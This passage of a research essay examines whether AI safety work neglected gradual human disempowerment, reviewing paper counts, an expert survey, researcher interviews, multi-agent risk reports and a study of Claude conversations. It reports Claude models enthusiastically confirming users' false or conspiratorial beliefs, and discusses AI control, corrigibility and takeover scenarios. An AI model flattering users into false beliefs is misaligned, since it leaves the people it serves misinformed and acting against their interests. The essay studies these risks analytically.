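The best-known count of technical safety work comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the 2023 advice on funding alignment research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the best-fitting category.

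| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (small models built to show misalignment) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
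| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues say that their count of zero for multi-agent safety understates what companies were doing, so it does not prove that the companies ignored structural risk. They searched the companies' websites, and a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. This search missed Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind researchers had built to see how well AI systems cooperate. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although the team did not describe its work as safety. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both sat on the board of a foundation that funds research on cooperative AI.

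Multi-agent safety is also a different subject from slow failure. Delaney and colleagues' examples include self-driving cars that collide because they fail to coordinate, pricing algorithms that collude, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. A dozen papers on flash crashes would have filled the empty row, but we would have learned nothing from them about whether people were gradually losing influence.

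The largest category, research on enhancing human feedback, arguably includes work on slow failure. This research helps people judge outputs that they could not easily judge alone, which could make developers less reliant on the measurable proxies in Christiano's story. If it counts, up to 39% of the papers dealt with one of the causes of slow failure, but the share may be zero if only work on the loss of human influence over society counts. Most of the papers are probably about making individual models behave well, and few were likely written with Christiano's police departments and legislatures in mind. The share therefore depends heavily on what counts as work on slow failure.

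Delaney and colleagues defined their scope in a way that excluded most work on structural risk. They described safe AI development as building systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks", the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called incomplete five years earlier. They mention "systemic AI safety", which deals with the contexts in which AI systems operate, as potentially valuable research that they did not cover. This was a reasonable choice for a study of how companies build models, but a paper about dependence on AI in government would not have fit any of their categories.

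Delaney and colleagues' discussion of incentives may be more useful here than their count. When one company's model causes an accident, people know whom to blame, so the company has a reputation to protect. When harm comes from the interaction of several companies' systems, responsibility may be unclear, and regulators will find it harder to write a rule that would have prevented the harm. Companies might also need to work together to study the problem, which could raise antitrust concerns. Delaney and colleagues therefore did not expect companies' incentives to shift strongly towards multi-agent safety, although they thought the subject would become more relevant to companies that sell AI agents. The argument is stronger for slow failure, because customers are unlikely to complain to a particular company that humanity has lost some of its influence.

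These results are out of date. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, because that research had barely begun, but by 2025 it was part of Google DeepMind's safety plan. A similar count today would probably find many papers on AI control. The count has not been updated, so it is unknown whether the number for multi-agent safety has changed as much.

### What experts wanted to fund

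In *Expert Survey* (2025), IAPS researchers O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked experts which technical research deserved more money. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Participants chose from 105 research areas and rated only those they knew. For each area, they said how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm ("importance") and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress ("tractability"). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores, each out of 5, to rank the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

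All six areas under "multi-agent interactions" came in the top 18. The areas under "cooperative AI and mechanism design" did much worse.

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| Safety and emergent functionality | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
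| Transparency and communication between agents | 16 | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) |
| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) |

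Technical researchers thought AI safety involved more than single models. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for places to test groups of AI systems. Together with the zero in the 2024 count, this recommendation suggests a gap between what experts thought important and what companies published. But most of the experts surveyed did not decide what companies published, and about half worked or studied at universities.

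The lower rows are more surprising. The area in the last row includes social choice and mechanism design, which means setting up rules so that self-interested parties reach a good result. This is close to the work on bargaining and cooperation that Critch had asked for, but its importance was rated 2.8, slightly below neutral. However, "managing conflicts between different values", which is also about combining the wishes of many people, came tenth with an importance of 4.5. Only four to seven people rated each area, so one enthusiast could move an area far up the list. People also rated only the categories they had chosen, so the high scores for multi-agent research may come largely from people who do that research.

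None of this measures support for work on slow failure. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and sociotechnical research because they wanted to compare technical work that acts on a model or its immediate surroundings. They also defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Someone who expected slow failure to make people richer, as Christiano did for its early stages, would have had to rate work on it as unimportant under this definition, even if they considered it the greatest risk. The closest topic to a societal one, "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", received too few ratings to appear in the ranking, as did every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy.

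The makeup of the sample is a more likely explanation for this than a lack of concern about power concentration. Of the 43 people who gave their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% named public policy or governance. The experts may have skipped the subject because they did not feel qualified to judge it.

### Staff and money

Head counts give a rough idea of how the wider field has grown. One public estimate from 2025 is that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. So in three years the field went from three technical workers for every non-technical one to nearly equal numbers. Even if only governance researchers were likely to work on slow failure, many more people were in a position to do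 so by 2025.

The figures are approximate, drawn from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of guesswork. Readers soon found one organisation listed twice. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising as the list improved, and suggested that the current total might also be much too low. The largest groups in the technical half were miscellaneous safety research, language model safety and interpretability. A person studying slow failure might be counted in the miscellaneous group or the non-technical half, or might work in a university department that is on neither list.

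No one appears to have published a count of the people or money devoted to slow failure, before 2025 or since. Funders sometimes publish figures for narrower subjects. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, wanted to spend $40 million on 21 areas of research, including experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned. Delaney and colleagues report that a British government agency had put £59 million into AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Without a similar figure for slow failure, we can't tell whether it received nothing or a little under other names.

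Published writing has increased since 2025, at least. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, cites four works from 2025, including the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that explicitly or implicitly adopt the idea of gradual disempowerment. The accounts of sudden catastrophe that it cites go back to 2008. These citations show that a literature on gradual disempowerment existed by 2026, but they are not a count of it.

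### Who belongs to the safety community

Whether "the safety community" neglected slow failure depends on who counts as part of the community. This issue came up in a forum exchange about whether AI safety researchers put too much faith in technical alignment. A critic argued that alignment is enough only if systemic effects, including gradual disempowerment, cause no catastrophe and the people in charge of AI are reliably responsible. He thought large parts of the community nevertheless behaved as if alignment were enough, including most people working on interpretability, deception and the oversight of advanced systems.

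An alignment researcher replied that this was circular, because a community defined as the people who work on interpretability, deception and oversight will necessarily do technical work instead of governance. A more ordinary definition, the researcher argued, would include organisations that work on or support governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had moved from technical research to governance, and large funders and career advisers were supporting both. Another technical researcher added that he worked on alignment because he was good at it, but gave almost all his donations to governance.

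The objection is strong, and it applies to the claim that nobody in technical research was responsible for slow failure. Imagine a field of 100 researchers, of whom 60 have technical training. Six study slow failure, including two of the technical researchers, who use computer simulations. One could report that 6% of the field works on slow failure, or that about 3% of the technical researchers do. If someone classifies economic simulation as social science and counts those two people under governance instead, the technical share falls to zero, even though their work hasn't changed.

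The critic reasonably replied, though, that he was mainly addressing AI companies and their allies. That makes the claim much easier to test, because anyone can look up who works for Google DeepMind and then check what they study, without first deciding whether it counts as safety. The 2024 count selected papers by company, but it included only those about accidents and misuse, so it can't test this claim. Someone could repeat it with every paper from the same companies and add a category for the loss of human influence, which would be informative even if no papers fell into it.

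The donor in the exchange also shows why it is risky to infer people's beliefs from where they put their effort. A researcher may think slow failure quite likely and still work on interpretability, because their skills are useful there or because they think others are better placed to prevent slow failure. This makes the contrast between the 2020 survey and the 2024 count hard to interpret. Clarke and his colleagues named universities, research institutes and funders as sources of respondents, but none of the three companies in the later count. The people who gave slow failure a probability of 10% or more may have been different people from those who left it out of their papers. Measuring the gap properly would require asking the same researchers how likely they think slow failure is and what they worked on last year.

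## Accounts by the researchers involved

Nobody has systematically asked researchers why they did or did not work on slow failure, but several have offered explanations. Their accounts mostly describe disagreement about whether slow failure was a serious risk, and a lack of usable ideas among those who thought it was. They contain little sign that researchers deliberately divided the work so that governance researchers took slow failure and alignment researchers took sudden takeover.

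In the gradual disempowerment paper, Kulveit and colleagues say that scenarios of sudden takeover motivated most work on existential risk from AI, in both governance and technical research. If so, alignment researchers did not hand slow failure over to governance researchers, because both groups were mainly working on sudden takeover.

This claim fits GovAI's recent output better than it fits Dafoe's essays, which kept returning to value erosion. People often make such claims when they introduce a new paper, and no count supports this one. But at least one coauthor, Krueger, was well placed to know, because he had been writing about the problem since 2020 and had complained in 2023 that few people in AI safety saw the risk as mainly structural.

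### Kulveit's conversations

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, gave a longer account in February 2025. He had spent about a year and a half discussing the argument, often with people who readily engaged with other arguments about existential risk. He noticed that they tended to avoid this one in similar ways.

Some of the people who discussed the problem with Kulveit kept relying on a different part of society to solve it. When he pointed out that automation could take away most people's economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute the wealth. When he said a state that no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes might not do so, they answered that culture and democratic institutions would force it to. When he said culture might also drift away from human interests, they looked for an economic or political solution.

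Each answer is reasonable by itself, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. Kulveit objects that a falling need for people weakens the protection they get from the economy, the state and culture all at once, and that each one that weakens leaves more for the others to do. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one in five chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, all three happen together only 0.8% of the time. If they all have the same cause, the figure could be as high as 20%.

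Kulveit met this response most often among people who specialised in one of the three. An economist might know a lot about automation and wages but assume that governments will keep working roughly as they do now. This would produce an unplanned division of labour in which each specialist believes that another field has the problem covered. One reader compared it to the bystander effect, in which nobody helps because everyone expects someone else to.

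Other people changed the subject. A researcher might accept that AI could make human labour less valuable, but then ask whether machines would really outcompete humans at giving massages instead of considering the effects on the state and culture. Others treated the argument as a version of a story they already knew, such as Christiano's account of influence-seeking patterns. They had some reason to, since Christiano published much of the slow-failure story in 2019, but the influence-seeking patterns are in the other half of his post.

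Kulveit called his account subjective and said that his co-authors had not agreed to it, although some had noticed surprisingly similar patterns. He ended by saying that he did not know what was really going on. His account is good evidence of what people said to him but weaker evidence of why they said it, because someone who believes an argument will find it hard to tell avoidance from ordinary disagreement. One critic made this point in reply, arguing that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and stop there. The person making the argument will think this is a bad reason to reject it, even when it is a good one.

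### Careers, funding and laboratories

Kulveit also thought that incentives discouraged people from working on slow failure. The founders of the leading AI companies worried about who would control AI and about its technical dangers, and the companies planned for a good outcome when influence over the technology seemed enough to achieve one. It is much less clear what an AI company can do about an economy that no longer needs people. A researcher who pursued that question would be asking whether the company's whole enterprise ends well even if everything works as intended.

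His example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei writes in detail about how AI might prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure genetic disorders. He accepts that the current economic system will eventually stop making sense, but says only that society will need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy. The essay is more detailed on medicine than on economics, though this may simply be because Amodei trained as a scientist and had more to say about biology.

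Kulveit thought that people outside the companies had built careers, funding and professional networks around particular ways of thinking about AI risk, and that slow failure called for different expertise. Universities did not help much, because grant applications are difficult for problems that cross several disciplines. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

These incentives are plausible, but Kulveit does not describe anyone who wanted to study slow failure and was refused money or permission. Examples such as rejected grant applications would be better evidence. The incentives also did not stop everyone who had worked at AI companies from studying slow failure. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment, according to 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026).

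### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

Alignment researchers often told Kulveit more directly that slow failure was not a top priority now, because people would either build aligned AI that could solve it or be doomed anyway. In 2021, Shulman had said something similar about multi-agent research. On this view, technical researchers should work on alignment first, and they don't need governance researchers to take over the rest.

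Kulveit replied by asking who the AI would be aligned with. The most capable systems will probably belong to a powerful company or a government, rather than to individuals whose interests they faithfully represent. By the time such systems exist, weaker AI may already have made these institutions less dependent on people and changed what they want from AI. The plan to let aligned AI solve the remaining problems later depends on ordinary people still having some say over what it does.

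One reader gave a better argument for waiting. Slow failure is supposed to happen even though millions of people can see it, because they cannot get society to act. The problem should be even harder to solve now, when hardly anyone can see it and the AI safety community spends perhaps $0.1 billion a year. The reader compared this to a small group in 1990 foreseeing the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020. It is hard to see what such a group could have done with that budget and a mediocre reputation. The reader wasn't sure the argument was right, and it seems too pessimistic about preparation that takes a long time, such as working out how to measure lost influence.

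A related objection is that alignment research on corrigibility already addresses slow failure. Corrigibility usually means that an AI system accepts human correction, but one alignment researcher used the word for something stronger, a system that works as an extension of its user. He compared using such a system to having prosthetic legs, and using an independent AI agent to being carried in a sedan chair. People with corrigible systems would become more capable themselves, so they would not need to hand over their decisions. He conceded that corrigibility was still a concept and far from a technical plan.

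If he is right, people working on corrigibility have been working on slow failure, even if they don't call it that. This only partly weakens the claim that no technical researchers were responsible for the problem, since nobody set up that work to reduce slow failure.

A co-author of the paper answered that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve collective action problems. He was uncertain, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He gave the example of several local governments in an arms race. Their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats. A government with a less sophisticated diplomat might also refuse any complicated deal for fear that the deal would later cause it to lose power.

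He also imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them, while other humans care only about their own growth and security. The advocates see what is happening, but they earn less than people with no monkeys to look after and gradually become a small, powerless constituency. Companies and the government keep driving up the cost of holding forest land until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

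The story shows how loyal helpers could fail to protect those they serve if serving them puts the helpers at a serious disadvantage. The monkeys lose partly because the story assumes they can't keep up, an assumption Christiano had disputed for owners who save and invest.

### Doubts about the risk

Other critics thought slow failure was unlikely. The critic who defended people's quick dismissals had read only the paper's summary, and he listed his reasons for stopping there. He expected AI to improve faster than the scenario seemed to require and power to be more concentrated. He also expected it to be hard to align AI with any goal, including those of a company or a state. He held these views weakly, but together they make slow failure unlikely, because something more sudden would happen first. Kulveit agreed that his argument matters most if people do not lose control suddenly, and he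 considered the risk of a sudden loss unacceptably high.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues for more work on structural risks. Its author compares researchers who focus on misalignment and misuse to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in the nineteenth century that Britain would run out of coal. Because Jevons expected a shortage, he did not ask what would happen if people kept burning fossil fuels for another century, so he had no chance of anticipating climate change or states that depend on oil revenue. Researchers who expect misaligned AI to take over might similarly never ask what happens if it doesn't.

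The comparison is a useful warning, but a coal shortage would not have killed everyone. If misaligned AI could kill everyone, researchers have good reason to deal with it first, even if they understand the later problems less well as a result. The author was also testing his aptitude for governance work when he wrote the post, so he was arguing about the field's priorities as a relative outsider. He thought that misalignment and misuse dominated discussions of both governance and safety. Kulveit and colleagues describe earlier work similarly.

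Some readers accepted much of the slow-failure scenario but denied that it was existential. One argued that if the AI systems obeyed their owners, a few people with greatly enhanced abilities would still decide the future. He thought humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everybody else, a view another reader found disgusting.

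As the exchange shows, someone who counts only harms to humanity's long-run potential can agree that most people will lose all their influence and still rank the problem below misalignment. The same critic also predicted that nobody would give AI systems strong property rights before knowing that they were aligned, so human owners would keep the wealth that the systems produced. This would do little for people who did not own the systems.

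These comments are clear evidence that disagreement about the risk kept some people away, but they do not show how common this was. Commenters on such a post are self-selected, and the typical respondent to the 2020 survey had taken slow failure seriously.

One supporter of the paper suspected that the word "gradual" made most readers think of decades, when the process could take a few years or even months. Another supporter described two phases, the first about alignment and the second about the struggle to keep people in control. A commenter warned that readers might conclude the second problem could wait. Competition between countries was already shaping how people built AI, so the two phases were likely to overlap.

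### Not knowing where to start

An alignment researcher who commented on Kulveit's post had not read the paper, but had heard similar arguments from a colleague a few months earlier. The researcher thought the arguments were important and could not refute them. But the researcher saw no way to act on them, while having plenty of ideas for technical alignment, and so felt an impulse to dismiss the arguments to justify continuing the familiar work. The researcher decided to continue anyway because the alignment work was going well, but hoped that others in alignment or governance would try to make progress on slow failure.

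This comment is probably the most informative. People rarely volunteer that they are tempted to dismiss an argument because it is inconvenient, and the researcher did not doubt the risk or claim that it was a governance problem.

Others also mentioned the lack of projects ready to work on. One reader thought most people knowingly passed over slow failure because it seemed vague and other threats gave them something to start on. He wanted Kulveit to work through detailed examples. If someone objected that the state would step in, for instance, he wanted Kulveit and the objector to try to describe what the state would look like in five years. Another participant, asked how researchers should divide their effort between slow failure and a sudden betrayal by AI, said slow failure was much less ready for people to work on and might require different skills anyway. The Effective Altruism Forum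 post gives similar reasons for the neglect of structural risks: they are hard to understand, depend on long projections and require difficult coordination.

A simpler explanation is that people are busy. One commenter knew the paper's authors and much of the related work, and still found the paper difficult after 20 or 30 minutes. He predicted that improving its arguments by half would win over few extra readers, while a recommendation from someone prestigious would win over many. Another admitted to praising many ideas and then not having time to act on them. So even people who agreed with Kulveit might not have done much work as a result.

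Rohin Shah's account of Google DeepMind suggests that the lack of concrete projects matters inside companies too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that outside researchers who want a company to use their work should bring either a solution or a way of measuring the problem. Because the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, his team is unlikely to use research that only improves understanding, unless the problem is central to its work. Most research on slow failure has aimed at understanding it.

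Shah also recalled a survey that asked Google DeepMind's researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. If that is typical, Kulveit was trying to change minds with an argument when that usually takes a demonstration, and a loss of influence that takes years is hard to demonstrate.

### Whose job it was

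The accounts contain less about a deliberate division of labour, and the clearest early statement from a leading alignment researcher is evidence against one. In *AMA*, Christiano (2021) answered readers' questions on the Alignment Forum on 28 April, four weeks after Critch published his production web story. One reader asked which research questions outside technical alignment would help AI go well.

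Christiano said that AI might speed up physical technology faster than people gained the wisdom to use it, that AI systems that were bad at negotiating might rashly commit people to binding agreements, and that persuasive AI-generated arguments might disrupt society's attempts to decide what it wants. He thought such problems called for both technical and institutional work. The technical work would often be rougher than alignment research, since it might just mean finding ways to use AI to reduce the harm. He also wanted better institutions and ways to enforce agreements, but said he had no detailed views about that field.

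Christiano did not think a problem became governance work just because it fell outside alignment. His description of the technical work as rough supports the view that researchers lacked well-defined problems. But he was not talking specifically about slow failure, which he had described two years earlier as an alignment failure.

Shah came closer to drawing a line between the fields in his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025. He expected that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, it would accelerate alignment research too, because the two kinds of work are so similar. He said governance needs "a totally different set of skills", and he doubted that most people who do it would want to use AI to speed it up. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some organisations were already planning to do so. Shah agreed, but said they were a small fraction of the people involved in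 governance. Wiblin headed his summary of this part of the interview "Accelerate AI governance, rather than alignment".

Shah was discussing a sudden acceleration of AI research and the need for someone to hold AI companies to account, so his remarks are only indirectly relevant to slow failure. But they show that the head of a large alignment team saw governance as a separate job that might delay everything else.

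Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan excluded structural risks because a developer was badly placed to solve them. When Wiblin asked what the plan would not prioritise, Shah said the biggest category was probably problems too far in the future. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and deals with later problems as they come up, because he thinks it would be hubris to claim to have foreseen them all. Both reasons could apply to slow failure. If the company is badly placed to solve it now, it will still be badly placed in ten years. A problem that is only distant should eventually reach the team's agenda, but slow failure is so gradual that it might never clearly do so.

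Shah stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the company. He said that if he had to change careers, speeding up governance would be one of the two things he would most like to do. He had no particular problems in mind for governments to solve, though he would be shocked if none arose. He had not thought much about how to speed up governance and did not know whether anyone else had.

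## Technical studies of slow failure before and since 2025

Several researchers said they took slow failure seriously but had no project to start on. Other technical researchers had been publishing agendas on closely related problems since 2020, and since 2025 a few have tried to measure or model disempowerment itself. Most of these studies deal with one part of slow failure, such as bargaining between AI systems or bad advice to a single user. Whether technical researchers had taken responsibility for slow failure therefore depends partly on which part of it one thinks matters most.

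### Cooperation between people and machines

Dafoe had a first draft of a technical agenda by August 2019, six months after the Lawfare essay. He published it with seven co-authors, all at DeepMind, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). *Open Problems* asked AI researchers to study situations in which people or machines could all be better off but cannot easily achieve this. It gave machine-learning researchers structural problems to solve, which the Lawfare essay had not done.

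The agenda sorts the abilities that cooperation requires into four groups, which Dafoe and his co-authors illustrate with self-driving cars. A car needs to understand others, for instance whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs to communicate, perhaps by warning the cars behind it about debris. It sometimes needs to make a commitment, because another driver may make room only if the car can promise to keep moving. Drivers as a group may also need institutions, such as a well-chosen congestion charge. Countries preparing for a pandemic need the same abilities. For example, a government that has agreed to share medical supplies will be tempted to keep them once an outbreak starts.

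Researchers would develop these abilities by building training environments in which AI systems can succeed only by cooperating, and would measure how well the systems cooperate. Dafoe and his co-authors wanted more research on cases where interests conflict, since trust and deception matter most there. They also wanted tools for people, such as reputation systems and software for group decisions.

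The paper's agenda covers part of slow failure. In Critch's story, company boards stop checking their automated chief executives. The boards have a commitment problem, and a device that let each of them prove it was still checking would fit well within the agenda. Critch exempted this paper from his complaint about technical researchers.

People's joint welfare can improve while they lose influence, as it does early in Christiano's story. The agenda aims to help "individuals, humans and machines" do better together, which could happen without people making any of the decisions. Better cooperation between AI systems could even speed up slow failure, since Critch's production web consists of automated firms that trade very successfully with one another. Dafoe and colleagues warn that groups can use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce outsiders, which comes close to this danger. However,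 they illustrate the global stakes with disarmament, nuclear war, climate change, commerce and pandemics, and do not include Dafoe's own idea of value erosion.

### Systemic safety

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, came much closer to describing slow failure. It lists several speculative hazards from advanced AI. One is "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many important functions to machines that know-how erodes and humanity can no longer govern itself. Others are AI systems that game faulty objectives, misinformation that makes people less rational, and groups that get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Together, these hazards make up most of Christiano's story and of Clarke's explanation of why people could not reverse the failure.

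Hendrycks and Mazeika also thought about risk structurally. They advised against looking for a single root cause of a failure, because feedback loops, incentives and pressure from competitors all contribute. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a similar argument about politics, but Hendrycks and Mazeika based theirs on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how complex and dangerous systems fail. Technical researchers could therefore reach structural ideas without learning them from governance researchers.

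Their guide summarises risk with a formula:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

The formula only shows how the factors interact and is not meant for calculating risk. It suggests a way slow failure could make other risks worse. Suppose a hospital uses AI to plan its staffing, and the people who once did this by hand retire without being replaced. Even if the system is as reliable as ever, each breakdown now poses a greater risk because the hospital is less able to cope with it.

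The guide divides technical safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". Systemic safety research aims to reduce risks from the wider system in which people use AI. Its definition gives malicious uses and poor "epistemics" (ways of forming beliefs) as examples. Research on these would mostly produce better security and better support for decisions. Better information could help people agree that they were losing control, but it would do less for a firm that already understood the problem and could not afford to stop delegating.

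Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as a running example of research that helps in several ways. An anomaly detector flags unusual behaviour before a system becomes more dangerous, but it might miss slow failure. If officials read slightly fewer of an AI system's recommendations each month before approving them, no month looks unusual compared with the one before. To notice the decline, someone would have to keep comparing the officials' current behaviour with their behaviour at a fixed date in the past.

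### Many agents at once

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called for technical research on slow failure. A conference version of their paper, *Position*, appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, so the request reached technical researchers. Its acceptance shows that reviewers thought the argument worth discussing, but does not show that anyone began the research.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most substantial technical report on groups of AI systems. It was written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports the field that Dafoe's agenda named. Its 44 authors include seven people at Google DeepMind, Alan Chan of GovAI, and Kulveit, who led one section. The report appeared a month after the gradual disempowerment paper but was not a response to it, since the foundation had begun preliminary discussions with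 the British government's AI safety task force in 2023.

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The report also covers seven factors that make these failures more likely, including selection pressures and unstable feedback loops.

In one of the report's own experiments, researchers trained two copies of a language model on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Another model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies, even though each specialised model followed its training correctly.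 Retraining either model would have fixed the problem, so this resembles a structural failure but is not strictly one.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) is more relevant to slow failure because it includes selection. As Hammond and colleagues describe it, AI agents repeatedly played a game in which each could gain by being selfish but all did better if they cooperated. New generations of agents could inherit the strategies that had worked. Groups of Claude agents continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini agents were often below 60%.

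Researchers could adapt this method to study slow failure by adding players that wait for a human decision and seeing whether the other agents keep dealing with them over many generations. All the players in the original experiment were AI agents, so it could show whether cooperation survives competition but not whether human influence does.

Because of how it defines conflict, the report by Hammond and colleagues covers the failure to cooperate, which Critch emphasised, better than the loss of leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues emphasised. The report counts an outcome as a conflict if some party could have done better without making any other party worse off. Critch's boards fit this definition, because all of them would be better off if they all kept their checks. But everyone else's agents could reach a perfectly efficient deal that left nothing for a person with no job, no shares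 and no AI agent to represent them, and this would not count as a conflict.

Hammond and colleagues predict that AI agents able to act alone will have a competitive advantage over systems that keep humans in the loop. They give this as a reason to expect many interacting agents, and most of their report is about what could go wrong between those agents. One passage on resilience comes closer to Kulveit's concern. In it, they note that many social processes work only because people are limited in number and ability, and they recommend identifying these processes before AI removes the limits. A public consultation, for instance, may work partly because nobody has time to write ten thousand letters.

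The report leaves out the alignment of individual AI systems because that problem can arise with a single system. Google DeepMind's safety plan, published two months later, covers individual models and leaves out structural risks. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but neither document covers the case where AI systems obey their owners and cooperate well with one another while most people lose influence.

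### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest direct study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individual users. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

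A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if the AI system confirms a false belief, or if the user leaves moral judgements or personal decisions to the system. For example, a user might have it write every message to a romantic partner and send them unchanged. Sharma and colleagues rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

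The analysis had four steps:

1. A small, cheap model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims.
2. A more capable model rated the remaining conversations. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message.
3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done.
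4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone, so that researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
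| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

The rates are low, but many people use AI assistants. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

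In these conversations, the Claude models usually confirmed what users already suspected, and did so enthusiastically, rather than inventing falsehoods. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of those users did not express regret, so a search only for regret would have missed them.

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models were released around then, but the increase took months, and the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who left ratings or how much users confided. People may also have stopped rating simple mistakes as the models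 improved, which would have made disempowering conversations a larger share of the sample.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. They also liked conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only for conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own, probably because those signs often included regret.

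This is the study's most important result for slow failure, because a thumbs up is the kind of measurable proxy that Christiano warned about, and people gave it to conversations that may have left them worse off. A company that trained its models to earn as many thumbs up as possible could unintentionally make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard part of Anthropic's training would have this effect. Developers use a preference model to predict which response people would prefer, and train the assistant towards responses that score well. The researchers generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and used a preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so in this test the training signal neither caused the problem nor corrected it.

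The exact rates are less reliable than the general patterns. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the main model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that was not severe. The first step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in. The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because many users who regret a decision never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

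### From one user to a society

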